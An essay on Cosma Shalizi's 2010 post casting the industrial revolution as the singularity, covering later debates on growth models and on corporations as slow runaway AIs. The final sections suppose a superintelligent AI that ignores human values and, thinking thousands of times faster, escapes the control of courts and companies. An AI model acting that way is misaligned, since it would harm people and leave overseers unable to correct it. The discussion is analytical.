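# Cosma Shalizi's "The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone": the industrial revolution as the singularity

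## 2010: what the post says, and the prediction it answers

The technological singularity is a predicted break in history after which technology, usually AI smarter than humans, makes the future unrecognizable and unpredictable. On November 28, 2010, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a blog post of a few hundred words, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, that this break had already happened and was the industrial revolution. He wrote that the vast inhuman systems described in science fiction about the singularity are markets and bureaucracies. The post drew a lot of attention for something so short. Shalizi's hand-kept list of places that took it up has 25 entries, including the novelist M. John Harrison and the journal *International Studies Quarterly*.

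### The prediction

The prediction dates from 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, and Good expected all later machines to come about this way. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

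The word "singularity" is older than Good's paper. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, tied the word to Good's loop. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he predicted that people would be able to create a greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might emerge from a computer, from a large network together with its users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biology. He expected that once this intelligence was driving progress, it would create still more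 intelligent successors on shorter and shorter time scales, and human models of the future would stop working.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then wrote a book about the idea, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, defines the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil predicted that it would come in 2045. All three men expected superintelligence, a mind or system that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task.

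### The title

"Past light-cone" is a term from physics, in which Shalizi took his doctorate before moving to statistics, which he teaches at Carnegie Mellon University. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can have affected us here and now only if light has had time to travel from it to us. Our past light-cone is the set of events that meet this condition. It includes almost every past event on Earth, since light travels a distance equal to the planet's diameter in less than a twentieth of a second. A singularity in our past light-cone is one that has already happened and whose effects can already have reached us.

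The title is probably also a joke. Kurzweil had compared the coming singularity to a black hole, which distorts whatever speeds toward its event horizon, the boundary past which nothing returns. The standard models of cosmology contain another singularity, the big bang, which is in everyone's past.

### The post, from the top

Shalizi opens with an "attention conservation notice", a mock warning that gives readers reasons not to read on. In it he calls the idea a "semi-crank pet notion" that he had held for years and was posting because he had no new thoughts. He also filed the post under "Modest Proposals", presumably after Jonathan Swift's satire. He evidently thought the idea had some merit, but he did not present it as a scholarly thesis and supplied no data.

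Felix Gilman's novel *The Half-Made World*, published that year, had brought the notion back to Shalizi's mind. It is a fantasy Western in which two demonic powers fight over an unfinished continent. The powers are the Gun, which stands for lawless violence, and the Line, which stands for industry and is ruled by 38 unkillable Engines, locomotives with minds. The political scientist Henry Farrell, later Shalizi's co-author, had praised the book on the blog Crooked Timber six weeks earlier, in a post also titled *The Half-Made World* (2010), and found the Engines "genuinely unsettling". In an essay for Farrell and Holbo's *The Rise of Ransom City Book Event* (2013), a collection on Gilman's fiction, Francis Spufford explained that the fantasy turns consequences of history into its causes. Noise, sickness, ugliness and uniformity were side-effects of the real industrial revolution, but in the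 novel they are what the Engines want for the world.

Shalizi then states his thesis that the singularity has happened, and that we call it the industrial revolution or "the long nineteenth century", historians' name for the period from about 1789 to the First World War. He writes that "It was over by the close of 1918," but gives no reason for the date. Readers soon disputed it, and he later dropped it.

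The core of the post is a checklist. Shalizi puts each mark of the singularity as a question and answers it "Check". In paraphrase, the marks are:

1. Technology grows exponentially yet unpredictably, so that even geniuses fail when they extrapolate it far ahead.
2. Human life changes massively and disorientingly, in its ecology, its mentality and its social organization.
3. The age-old constraints of space and time fall away.
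4. People embrace the fusion of humanity and machines.
5. Vast, inhuman, distributed systems arise that process information, communicate and control.
6. Those systems have an implacable drive to expand and to pull more and more of the world into their sphere.

He gives no examples for the first four, but some are easy to find. People in the nineteenth century said the railway and the telegraph annihilated space and time, and the Atlantic cable of 1866 cut the time for news to travel between London and New York from more than a week to minutes.

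Kurzweil's chapter is the closest match for this part of the list. He predicts exponential growth, an irreversible change in human life, and the end of any distinction between human and machine. But Shalizi's first mark, "exponential yet basically unpredictable", combines Kurzweil's exponential growth with Vinge's unpredictability, and the two positions conflict. Kurzweil thinks the exponential makes forecasting possible. He says the pace of change doubles every decade, so over a century it multiplies by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and this is roughly how he concludes that the twenty-first century will have about a thousand times the progress of the twentieth. Vinge described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future".

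In the fifth mark, Shalizi identifies the systems he means, mostly by allusion, as "the self-regulating market system" and "modern bureaucracies", the latter "public or private". A bureaucracy here is any organization that governs by written rules, fixed categories and offices rather than personal ties, so a railway company qualifies as much as a ministry. The first phrase comes from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, whose book *The Great Transformation* (1944) also gave Shalizi the name of another category he filed the post under. Polanyi meant an economy in which prices alone direct production, including the use of land and labour. He argued that older societies had markets but did not leave land and labour to them.

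Polanyi does not fit the checklist perfectly. He thought a fully self-regulating market was a utopia that no society could survive for long, and he described how each step toward it provoked factory laws, tariffs and other protections. Those protections are hard to reconcile with an "implacable" expansion, but many of them came through state bureaucracies, which are also on Shalizi's list.

In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Friedrich Nietzsche calls the state "the coldest of all cold monsters" and says it lies when it claims to be the people. Shalizi extends the phrase to markets and private companies. He says these systems treat men and women "like straw dogs", an image from the *Daodejing*, the Chinese classic attributed to Laozi. The passage says that heaven and earth are not humane and treat all things as straw dogs, which were figures that worshippers handled with reverence during a rite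 and threw away afterwards. The image suggests indifference rather than malice. Shalizi says the systems are indifferent even to those "whose minds and bodies instantiate them", such as the clerks and traders who help make up bureaucracies and markets.

Shalizi closes by asking why, if the singularity is so plainly behind us, science fiction keeps putting "a pale mirage of it" in the future. He answers tentatively with an image from G. W. F. Hegel, who wrote that the owl of Minerva, the Roman goddess of wisdom, flies only at dusk, meaning that philosophy understands an age only when it is ending. Shalizi suggests that it is still late afternoon, because the transition is over but the age it opened is not, so nobody yet understands it. In his version of the image, science-fiction writers are dozing and dreaming of things they half saw earlier in the day.

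### "Drive"

Much of the post's meaning depends on a parenthesis in which Shalizi qualifies the sixth mark. He writes that "drive" is the best he can do, because "agenda" and "purpose" are too anthropomorphic and fail to acknowledge how new and strange these assemblages are. He describes them as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating."

In Gilman's novel *The Half-Made World*, the Line began when men built the first Engines and realized they had made something with "its own mind and its own will to expand". Abigail Nussbaum quotes this passage in her *Strange Horizons* review. Shalizi keeps the expansion but not the mind or the will. He claims that the networks behave this way, spreading and continuing to spread, and that nobody should explain this by attributing an intention to them.

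Shalizi does not say what causes the expansion. In markets, at least, it could happen without anyone intending it. Firms that reinvest their profits outgrow firms that don't, so growing firms eventually do most of the business. This explanation does not come from the post.

The words "as we experience intelligence" are harder to interpret. Shalizi may mean that the systems calculate without being intelligent at all, or that they are intelligent in a way foreign to us. "Not even" suggests the first reading, but the wording allows both. People who later summarized the post tended to choose one.

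Some of those paraphrases are stronger than anything in the text. Shalizi never calls markets and bureaucracies AIs, or superhuman, which would put them on a scale with people and rank them above us. He doesn't call them optimizers either, although that word comes closest, because a mindless network that always expands might seem to qualify. An optimizer is a system, with or without a mind, whose workings push some particular measurable quantity up or down. Shalizi says that the networks expand and that they calculate, but he doesn't say what they calculate for, or that the calculating makes them expand.

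### Does the argument work?

Shalizi lists the marks of a singularity, shows that the industrial revolution has all of them, and concludes that it was the singularity. This argument is valid only if having the marks is enough to make something a singularity. It isn't enough for Good and Vinge, who define the event by its cause, a mind greater than ours that goes on to design its successor. Shalizi's list covers the upheaval and the systems that come out of it but omits this cause, and nothing in the world of 1918 would have met that criterion.

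"For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote in 1993. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He remarked that even von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. His reason for emphasizing superhumanity was that intelligence speeds up problem-solving. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected a greater mind to run those experiments faster still, producing a jump as large as the one from animals to us. The industrial revolution greatly sped up manufacture, transport and messages, but human brains still did the inventing at their usual speed.

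Four months before Shalizi's post, Vinge (2010) said in notes for a talk at an AI conference that the singularity would be "qualitatively different" from the industrial revolution and the development of agriculture, because the leading intelligences afterwards would be beyond us. He had long thought the best precedent was the rise of humans among the animals, but he had come to think that the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a closer one. This argument would probably have been enough to answer Shalizi.

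The checklist works better against Kurzweil, because his definition is mostly about effects. He also concedes that growth rates will stay finite, and that the change will appear to rupture history only to humans who have not enhanced themselves. But if the rupture depends on where the observer stands, then an observer in 1750 could reasonably claim one too. If technology grows exponentially, following *x*(*t*) = *x*₀*e*^(*rt*), then *x*(*t* + *s*) = *e*^(*rs*)*x*(*t*), so shifting the starting date only rescales the curve. From any point on it, the past looks flat and the future looks nearly vertical. No date on such a curve is special, which is a problem for singling out 2045, and also for singling out 1918. Kurzweil can partly answer this by pointing out that the exponent often grows too. He also expects machine intelligence to become trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided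 human intelligence, which has no parallel in the nineteenth century.

The Text Patterns blog at The New Atlantis made a different complaint. It argued that a singularity that can happen without our noticing, or whose occurrence is open to debate, cannot be the one its believers hope for: "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all." (An eschaton is the end of the world, or of history.) This seems right about what believers hope for, but less convincing about the event itself. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge allowed for a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting years whose exact beginning and end might be debatable. And people certainly noticed the industrial revolution, though they didn't call it a singularity.

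Shalizi could answer the main objection, the missing mind, by saying that markets and bureaucracies are the greater minds, but he would have to take back his description of them as "not even intelligent". Others have described groups in similar terms. Vinge's 1993 routes to the singularity include a network that "wakes up" together with its users, and in his 2005 talk he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* treats groups and institutions as intelligences that routinely outperform individual people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and said that companies and the scientific community do not count. He argued that they can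 do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and at many tasks they are much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

Shalizi's better option is to drop the requirement of a superhuman mind. As Ulam reported it, von Neumann's singularity was only a point beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue, and the industrial revolution has a strong claim to be one. Vinge chose to define the singularity by superhuman intelligence, and he more or less admits that this is a choice when he writes "for me". Shalizi could then say that much of what people dread in a superintelligence, living inside something enormous that nobody steers and that is indifferent to them, turned out not to require any intelligence. The checklist, as far as it goes, supports that claim.

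The drawback is that "singularity" now covers two different kinds of event, and having been through one is little evidence about whether the other is coming. Shalizi's last paragraph calls the future singularity a mirage and uses the owl of Minerva to explain why writers might dream it up. Both images assume that the future singularity is imaginary. The checklist gives no reason to think so, since a world that had its industrial revolution by 1918 could still build Good's machine later.

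## 2010 to 2016: readers dispute when the break came and whether it was the only one

The post's first readers disputed its date more than its logic. In *The Singularity Is Over*, the economist J. W. Mason agreed with almost all of it. He had written a post with the same title a couple of months earlier but couldn't get it to work. He would only replace "the self-regulating market system" with "capital", which he thought more precise, though he didn't say why. Karl Marx used "capital" to mean money spent to get more money back, so expansion is part of the definition. Markets need not expand, since villagers can trade eggs for cloth on the same scale for centuries. Mason's word would therefore explain the "drive" of Shalizi's economic systems, but not that of government ministries.

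Mason also thought technology had advanced more slowly in the past half-century than in any fifty years since the late eighteenth century. That would lend some support to Shalizi's claim that the transition is over. But Mason named no measure, and output figures don't plainly show a slowdown. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that US output per head has grown at a remarkably steady rate since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year. Both men could be right if each advance now takes more research than the last, and Roodman cites evidence that it does. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plainer account of the work from the philanthropic funder where he wrote the paper, now called Coefficient Giving, he points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so a slow half-century doesn't prove that the change has finished.

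### Was it over by 1918?

A week after the post appeared, the science-fiction editor Patrick Nielsen Hayden (2010), in *Awaiting the owl*, reproduced it in full on the blog Making Light, where it drew 145 comments. Several commenters saw the First World War as the turning point of modern history, and one, Fragano Ledgister, thought that if any single event could be called the singularity, it was probably the war. The novelist Charles Stross noted that most of the great powers were more or less absolute monarchies before the war, and that virtually no hereditary dictatorships were left by 1919. A commenter called heresiarch, whose field was East Asia, replied that the war had little effect there compared with the Great Depression. Heresiarch added that if industrialization was the singularity, it still hadn't covered the globe. A reader of Mason's post said the same about China.

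The economic historian Brad DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, adopted the thesis but divided the change into two stages. From 1750 to 1870 the British industrial revolution opened up the possibilities, and from 1870 to 2010 the world settled into the patterns it is likely to grow into. When he republished the piece years later, he dated the singularity from 1776 to 1914 in a new introduction. DeLong starts around 1750 because he thinks economic life then began to change fast enough to drive events and become the main story. Before that, an economy changed so little over a century that historians could treat it as background.

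DeLong's version is also more cheerful. For him the break is mostly a change in what people do all day. Machines have taken over the digging, weaving and hauling, while people in the richest places teach, nurse and entertain one another. He says little about cold monsters. He agrees with heresiarch that the change is incomplete. By his figures, only 10% of people lived in countries where income per head was above $20,000 a year, and he expected the rest to spend much of the next two centuries climbing to that level. Farrell later took a similar view, that the break is still under way.

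This objection seems right to me about geography, but Shalizi could give up the 1918 date and keep the rest of his argument, as he eventually did.

### Earlier breaks

Many commenters at Making Light objected that the industrial revolution had predecessors, and proposed printing, writing, farming, and Sumer 5,000 years ago. Andrew Plotkin listed six such changes, from the invention of language to the computer. A commenter called Evan preferred the term "phase change". Water heated from 200 to 400 kelvin goes through two abrupt changes, melting and boiling, and Evan saw no reason why history should have only one. He thought the industrial revolution looked bigger than the others only because it is closer to us.

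The writer Gord Sellar had made a similar list six years earlier in *The Singularity Is Not Upon Us* (2004), though nothing suggests that Shalizi knew of it. Sellar counted three past singularities (language, agriculture and writing) and left out industry. He counted a change as a singularity if people from before it could not understand the people who came after. He then added a stricter test: if a normal child with genes like ours can adapt to the new world, no singularity has occurred. Farming and writing fail this test, since a child born to hunter-gatherers can learn to read, so language is the only possible singularity left on his list.

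Shalizi can partly reply with his checklist. Farming changed human ecology, mentality and social organization at least as much as steam did, and the temple offices of Sumer kept written accounts, so they were arguably early bureaucracies. But neither farming nor the temple offices fused people with machines or did much to abolish distance.

Bruce Cohen, another commenter, offered a better reason to single out the last few centuries. He argued that there is always some distance into the future beyond which people know basically nothing, and that within the last three centuries this distance became shorter than a human life. People could then watch their own education go out of date. Peter Erwin made the related point that human timescales are fairly fixed, so the same amount of change has a different effect when it takes less than a generation instead of a century. Comparing change with human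 timescales picks out a period even on a smooth exponential curve, where no date is mathematically special.

### Growth rates

Growth figures are one way to check whether there was a break at all. The economist Robin Hanson had used them two years before Shalizi's post, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics of the Singularity* (2008). He described history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant interval, separated by much shorter transitions. Before farming, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years. For most of the past 7,000 years, world output doubled about every 900 years, and within the last few centuries the doubling time fell to about 15 years. Hanson took most of the output figures from DeLong.

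A doubling time of *T* years means yearly growth of 2^(1/*T*) − 1. The table applies this formula to Hanson's rounded doubling times and adds a hypothetical next mode, doubling 60 times as fast as industry, just as industry doubles 60 times as fast as farming.

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 0.0003% | 0.02% |
| Farming | 900 years | 0.08% | 5.5% |
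| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 25-fold |
| Next, if 60 times faster | 3 months | 16-fold | 10⁸⁴-fold |

The last column supports Cohen. In a farming world, the economy grew by about a twentieth over a long life, which hardly anyone would have noticed amid good and bad harvests. In an industrial world, it grows 25-fold over the same span. The bottom right-hand figure is larger than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a growth mode that fast could not last close to a lifetime.

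Hanson concluded that the industrial revolution was "clearly" an event "worthy of the name 'singularity'", which is Shalizi's thesis. He also concluded that farming was an earlier one and that another could lie ahead. He guessed that it would come from machines able to do most human mental work, because labour is the one input that matters to every part of the economy. Anyone who uses the same figures as evidence of a past break therefore has to allow for a future one. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* argues more cautiously that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another acceleration.

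Hanson's own forecast for the next doubling time was a week to a month, which is shorter than three months. The reason is probably in his earlier technical paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), where he fitted the history of world output in two ways. The first adds the growth modes together. It gives industry a doubling time of 15 years but needs an extra mode, doubling every 58 years, to cover the period after 1730. The second, which he preferred, lets old and new modes reinforce each other, so the transition can be slow. It puts farming's doubling time at 909 years and industry's at 6.3. On this fit the world hasn't yet reached industry's full speed, and a jump like the earlier ones would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

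The two fits also differ on Shalizi's date. In the first, industry becomes the largest part of the world economy in 1903, so "over by the close of 1918" is a reasonable guess. In the second, this doesn't happen until 2020, so the transition was still in progress when Shalizi wrote. The average errors, 1.8% and 1.7%, are too close to give much reason to prefer either fit.

There is even less evidence for the forecast of another jump, because there are only two earlier transitions to learn from, or three counting the growth of animal brains. When Hanson assumed that industry would last for as many doublings as hunting or farming had, his preferred fit put the arrival of the next mode in 1976 or 1996.

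### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

None of Hanson's modes ever reaches infinity. In exponential growth, a quantity *y* grows in proportion to its size, d*y*/d*t* = *sy*, so its doubling time stays the same, and at every date it is finite. Erwin pointed out in the Making Light thread that a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where a quantity becomes infinite, needs something faster, such as hyperbolic growth. The growth rate itself then rises with size:

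d*y*/d*t* = *sy*^(1+*B*), with *B* > 0.

The solution is *y* = [*sB*(*t*ₛ − *t*)]^(−1/*B*), which goes to infinity at the finite date *t*ₛ. When *B* = 1, *y* is proportional to 1/(*t*ₛ − *t*), so it doubles every time the remaining time halves. With 200 years left, the first doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 200 years.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of almost exactly this kind to two thousand years of population estimates and announced that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the real margin of error was five and a half years either way. The curve had failed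 well before 2026. With *B* = 1 the yearly growth rate is one divided by the number of years left, so by 2020 the population should have been growing by about 15% a year, but it was growing by about 1%.

Hanson's best hyperbola for world output reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average, far more than his exponential modes did. Roodman later fitted a hyperbolic model that allows for random shocks, and it fit much better. He estimated *B* at 0.55, which means that, shocks aside, each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. His median date for infinite output is 2047, but he doesn't believe output can become infinite. He takes the result to mean that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

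Roodman's model, unlike Hanson's, is hard to reconcile with Shalizi's view. On Roodman's graph of world output, one line fits so well that the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations". If that is right, the industrial revolution was part of a curve that had been steepening for thousands of years, not a break. The physicist Victor Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, found a pattern between these two. In his population data, growth is exponential at first, gradually becomes faster than that, and turns hyperbolic only around 1700.

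*The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* claims only exponential growth, so its singularity is a metaphor and involves no infinity. But a single exponential has no break either, so Shalizi needs a switch from a slow exponential to a much steeper one, which is what Hanson describes.

The evidence may never be good enough to show which picture is right. DeLong estimated early output from population figures, which are themselves rough, by assuming a link between population growth and income per head. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a contributor who had built his own model conceded that the data are so bad that "fancy math" may give no more insight than talking it over.

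### What the nineteenth century can teach

The international relations scholars Barry Buzan and George Lawson argued in *The Global Transformation*, a 2013 article they expanded into a book, that their discipline spent little time on the nineteenth century and so failed to understand the origins of the modern international order. They traced that order to industrialization, "rational state-building" and ideologies of progress such as liberalism and socialism. The first two roughly match Shalizi's markets and bureaucracies, but his list doesn't include ideologies.

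Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon (2013) replied in the same journal, *International Studies Quarterly*, with *Singularity or Aberration?*, arguing that the lessons of the period are far from obvious. The century may have been an aberration, in which Western Europe and its offshoots temporarily displaced the traditional centres of wealth and power, or a singularity, in which the industrial takeoff permanently changed how politics, culture and economics relate to one another. They argued that in either case it has less to teach about the present. This is presumably because it would show how the world works either under conditions that have since passed or during a change that happens only once.

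This is a good argument against looking to the nineteenth century for parallels, but Buzan and Lawson could give a different reason for studying it. According to Jennifer Mitzen's review of *The Global Transformation*, they argue that the transformation still shapes the international system. One can study an institution's origins without expecting them to be repeated.

The dispute continued in a 2016 symposium on the book. In *The Global Transformation: More Than Meets the Eye*, Musgrave and Nexon (2016) said that the book lacked an explicit theory of change, and so gave little guidance on how to apply its lessons to emerging trends. Buzan and Lawson (2016) answered in *Theory, History, and the Global Transformation* that no general theory of change is available. They rejected the label "econocentric" and denied that any one of their three processes was the master cause. They argued that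 the processes combined in a particular place and time, that this combination cannot be repeated, and that the same three processes would explain little or nothing in another epoch.

Hanson's forecast depends on the opposite assumption, that the farming and industrial transitions were the same kind of event and that a third would resemble them. If Buzan and Lawson are right, the earlier transitions provide very little evidence about how fast a third would be or when to expect it. That would weaken the case for Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks, but it would not make another break less possible.

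## From 2017: companies compared with runaway AI, and the replies

Shalizi compared the singularity with a whole period of history. Science-fiction writers brought a narrower comparison into the debate about AI risk, between runaway AI and the business corporation. Charles Stross made an early version of it in his blog post *Invaders from Mars* on December 10, 2010, twelve days after Shalizi's post. He wanted to explain why so many people feel that voting changes nothing. In the passage reproduced in Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010), he blames "non-human entities with non-human goals", which reward people who cooperate and flatten those who resist, and concludes that we are living in the aftermath of an alien invasion.

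On the same day, Peter Frase (2010), in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*, replied that the argument is really about capitalism, much the same correction that Mason had suggested to Shalizi. Frase added that since people made these aliens, a robot takeover would be a better allegory. Futurismic set a passage by the economist Paul Krugman against Stross's. Krugman blamed the financial crisis on greedy individuals who had used companies such as Lehman Brothers to enrich themselves, often ruining the companies. This is a problem for the view that a company is a single agent, because an agent bent on its own survival wouldn't let its managers loot it.

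In December 2017, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared companies to runaway AI in a BuzzFeed essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang 2017). He started from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is supposed to pick strawberries and ends up covering the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought every technology startup wishes it could do the same, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly. The imaginary AI lacks what he called insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. He argued that companies are machines with the same defect. The people who run them presumably have insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

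Later that month Stross gave a talk, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year British law first let anyone register a company for a fee. He compared them with the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, even if that uses up everything people need. On this view, Musk's car company, Tesla, is a battery maximizer. Stross said that whatever a company makes, it also has the implicit goal of generating revenue.

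Neither the essay nor the talk mentions Shalizi, and there is no sign that either writer took the comparison from him. Stross had commented on Shalizi's argument at Making Light, but he had been working with similar ideas for years. His novel *Accelerando* (2005) already features hostile AIs descended from trading systems.

### Goals and drives

Shalizi attributed only a "drive" to his systems. Stross says that companies "have goals", and Chiang says they pursue them with "monomaniacal focus". The difference affects what anyone could do about companies. Chiang ends by asking companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, which makes sense only if something in a company can reconsider its goals. But by his own account, the market gives managers no reason to reconsider them.

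Some of what Stross says fits "drive" better than "goals". He points out that companies that don't make money fail or are bought by bigger ones, whatever the people inside them want. He also concedes that real companies have several agendas: their stated business, profit, expansion into new markets, and the wishes of whoever is in charge. When a listener asked whether he meant the comparison literally, Stross answered "Almost literally". He likened a company to a box full of people who follow rules to turn inputs into outputs, and saw little difference between that and software.

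### Three conclusions from one comparison

People have drawn at least three conclusions from the comparison, and each needs different evidence. Chiang concludes that the fear of superintelligent AI is a displaced fear of capitalism, which is a claim about the people who are afraid. He also concludes that companies are the more urgent problem, which depends on how likely, how bad and how near each danger is. Stross uses companies to predict how AI will behave, which depends on whether the two work in similar ways. He rejects the singularity, which he considers a religious idea, but he expects new kinds of AI to warp society even more than companies have.

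The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in January 2018 in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He began by agreeing that companies resemble superintelligent AIs, since both are "non-human optimizers" that neglect most of what people value. In his example, Facebook's employees know that people value meeting their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence could likewise understand human values and ignore them.

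Alexander then argued that the likeness between companies and runaway AI is no evidence against the danger of runaway AI. Calling the Pentagon's budget the real black hole doesn't settle whether black holes exist. He considered Chiang's argument worse than one based on a loose metaphor, because companies and runaway AI resemble each other in how they work. Stars and fusion power plants do too, and it would be strange to conclude that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant. If anything, he argued, the existence of one non-human optimizer that neglects human values makes a second more believable.

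Alexander next criticized the diagnosis of projection, the psychologists' term for attributing one's own traits to someone else. He said he is very reluctant to make this diagnosis even with his own patients. If a woman says her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she is the one who hates them, and then find out that the husband is abusing them. Alexander also argued that resemblances between people and their ideas can be found for any idea. As an example, he gave a mock proof that physicists invented black holes because star physicists suck up their universities' resources.

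Finally, Alexander said that Chiang had the history wrong. Worry about superintelligence came from Bostrom at Oxford and from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and philosophers and scientists endorsed it before Silicon Valley's billionaires did. Alexander could have gone back further, to Good in 1965. Chiang could answer that he was explaining why the idea appeals to billionaires, wherever it came from. Chiang may be right about that, but the idea could still be true even if it appeals to them for bad reasons.

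One of Alexander's readers offered a better defence, arguing that Chiang's subject is capitalism and that he uses AI only to illustrate it. This fits much of the essay, but Chiang also writes that the doomsayers' fears, though probably genuine, don't reflect a real threat. He argues mainly that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could take almost any form, including a benevolent genie or a mathematician absorbed in abstract proofs. As another reader replied, this works against him, because it would be surprising if nearly all of those forms were safe.

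The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) put the objection more briefly in *Two excellent contemporary writers*. He summarized Chiang as arguing that capitalism and superintelligent AI both optimize for something poorly aligned with human well-being, that only capitalism exists so far, and that only capitalism is therefore a real danger. He called the last step a non sequitur. He is right, because the step needs a further premise, that something that doesn't exist yet won't become dangerous later. Without that premise, Chiang can still say that capitalism is the danger we face now.

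That weaker claim doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. Chiang supported it by pointing to Google, Facebook and Amazon, which dominated their markets but escaped antitrust action because they didn't raise prices for consumers. He gave much less attention to how likely a dangerous AI was, though ranking the two dangers requires an estimate of both. Another of Alexander's readers doubted that the two concerns compete, arguing that the companies most likely to build a dangerous AI are those that put money first, so making companies behave better would also reduce the risk from AI.

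Katja Grace of AI Impacts used the comparison to question the basic case for AI risk, since companies are powerful and haven't destroyed humanity. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that the US and Chinese governments are a better test because they are much more powerful than any company. Their record is less reassuring because they have nuclear arsenals. Both Grace's argument and Stross's preview depend on how closely organizations resemble a superintelligence.

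### Are organizations superintelligent?

Bostrom excluded companies from his definition of superintelligence in 1998. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides the idea into three kinds. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* explains that a speed superintelligence thinks like a human but much faster, a collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds, and a quality superintelligence has better thoughts. Companies come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves even that term for systems far more powerful than any existing group. A company can design every part of a smartphone at once because the work can be split into pieces that one person can handle.

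Many jobs can't be divided among workers. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010. The company wouldn't play much better than the best player on its staff, so it would lose to the world champion. Similarly, in 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team that anyone on the internet could join by voting on the moves. Boeing, by contrast, designs far better airliners than any one of its engineers could.

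The simplest difference between companies and a runaway AI is speed. Ten thousand programmers can't write an operating system in a minute, because each step depends on the one before. The best reply is that a company can escape control just by being faster than whatever is supposed to control it. Stross noted that Uber had been spreading around the world for eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. This shows that slow systems can escape control, but an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people would be much further ahead of courts, and of companies too.

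A company also can't copy its best engineer, while an AI developer can copy a program for the price of the computers that run it. Companies can copy their procedures, as a coffee chain does across thousands of shops, and they keep running when staff leave. But written procedures leave out much of what makes an expert valuable, whereas a copy of an AI would have all of the original's abilities.

Large organizations are also hard to coordinate. A hundred people form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, too many for everyone to keep everyone else informed. A hierarchy needs only 99 reporting lines, but managers then have to summarize. If each manager passes on a tenth of what he or she hears, a thousandth of it survives three levels. *The UFAI among us*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, complains that companies pass information down well and up badly. Their members also have careers and consciences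 of their own, while copies of one AI could in principle cooperate perfectly. When a commenter elsewhere on the forum objected that organizations suffer from severe diminishing returns, another answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway." The reply is fair, since an organization can waste most of its members' intelligence and still be far more capable than any of them, but it doesn't show that organizations could keep up with a system that wastes less.

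The most basic limit on a company is that its best idea has to fit in some employee's head. AISafety.info gives the example of general relativity, which ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered. An airliner is a partial exception, since no engineer understands all of it, but somebody had to think of each part.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* offers a stronger reply. It argues that an organization includes its computers, so the size of a skull doesn't limit it. In 2016, for example, a company owned by Google beat one of the best Go players in the world with AlphaGo, a program that played moves no employee would have found. But this reply makes companies superhuman at such tasks only by counting their AI, so it can't support the original claim that they were superhuman without it.

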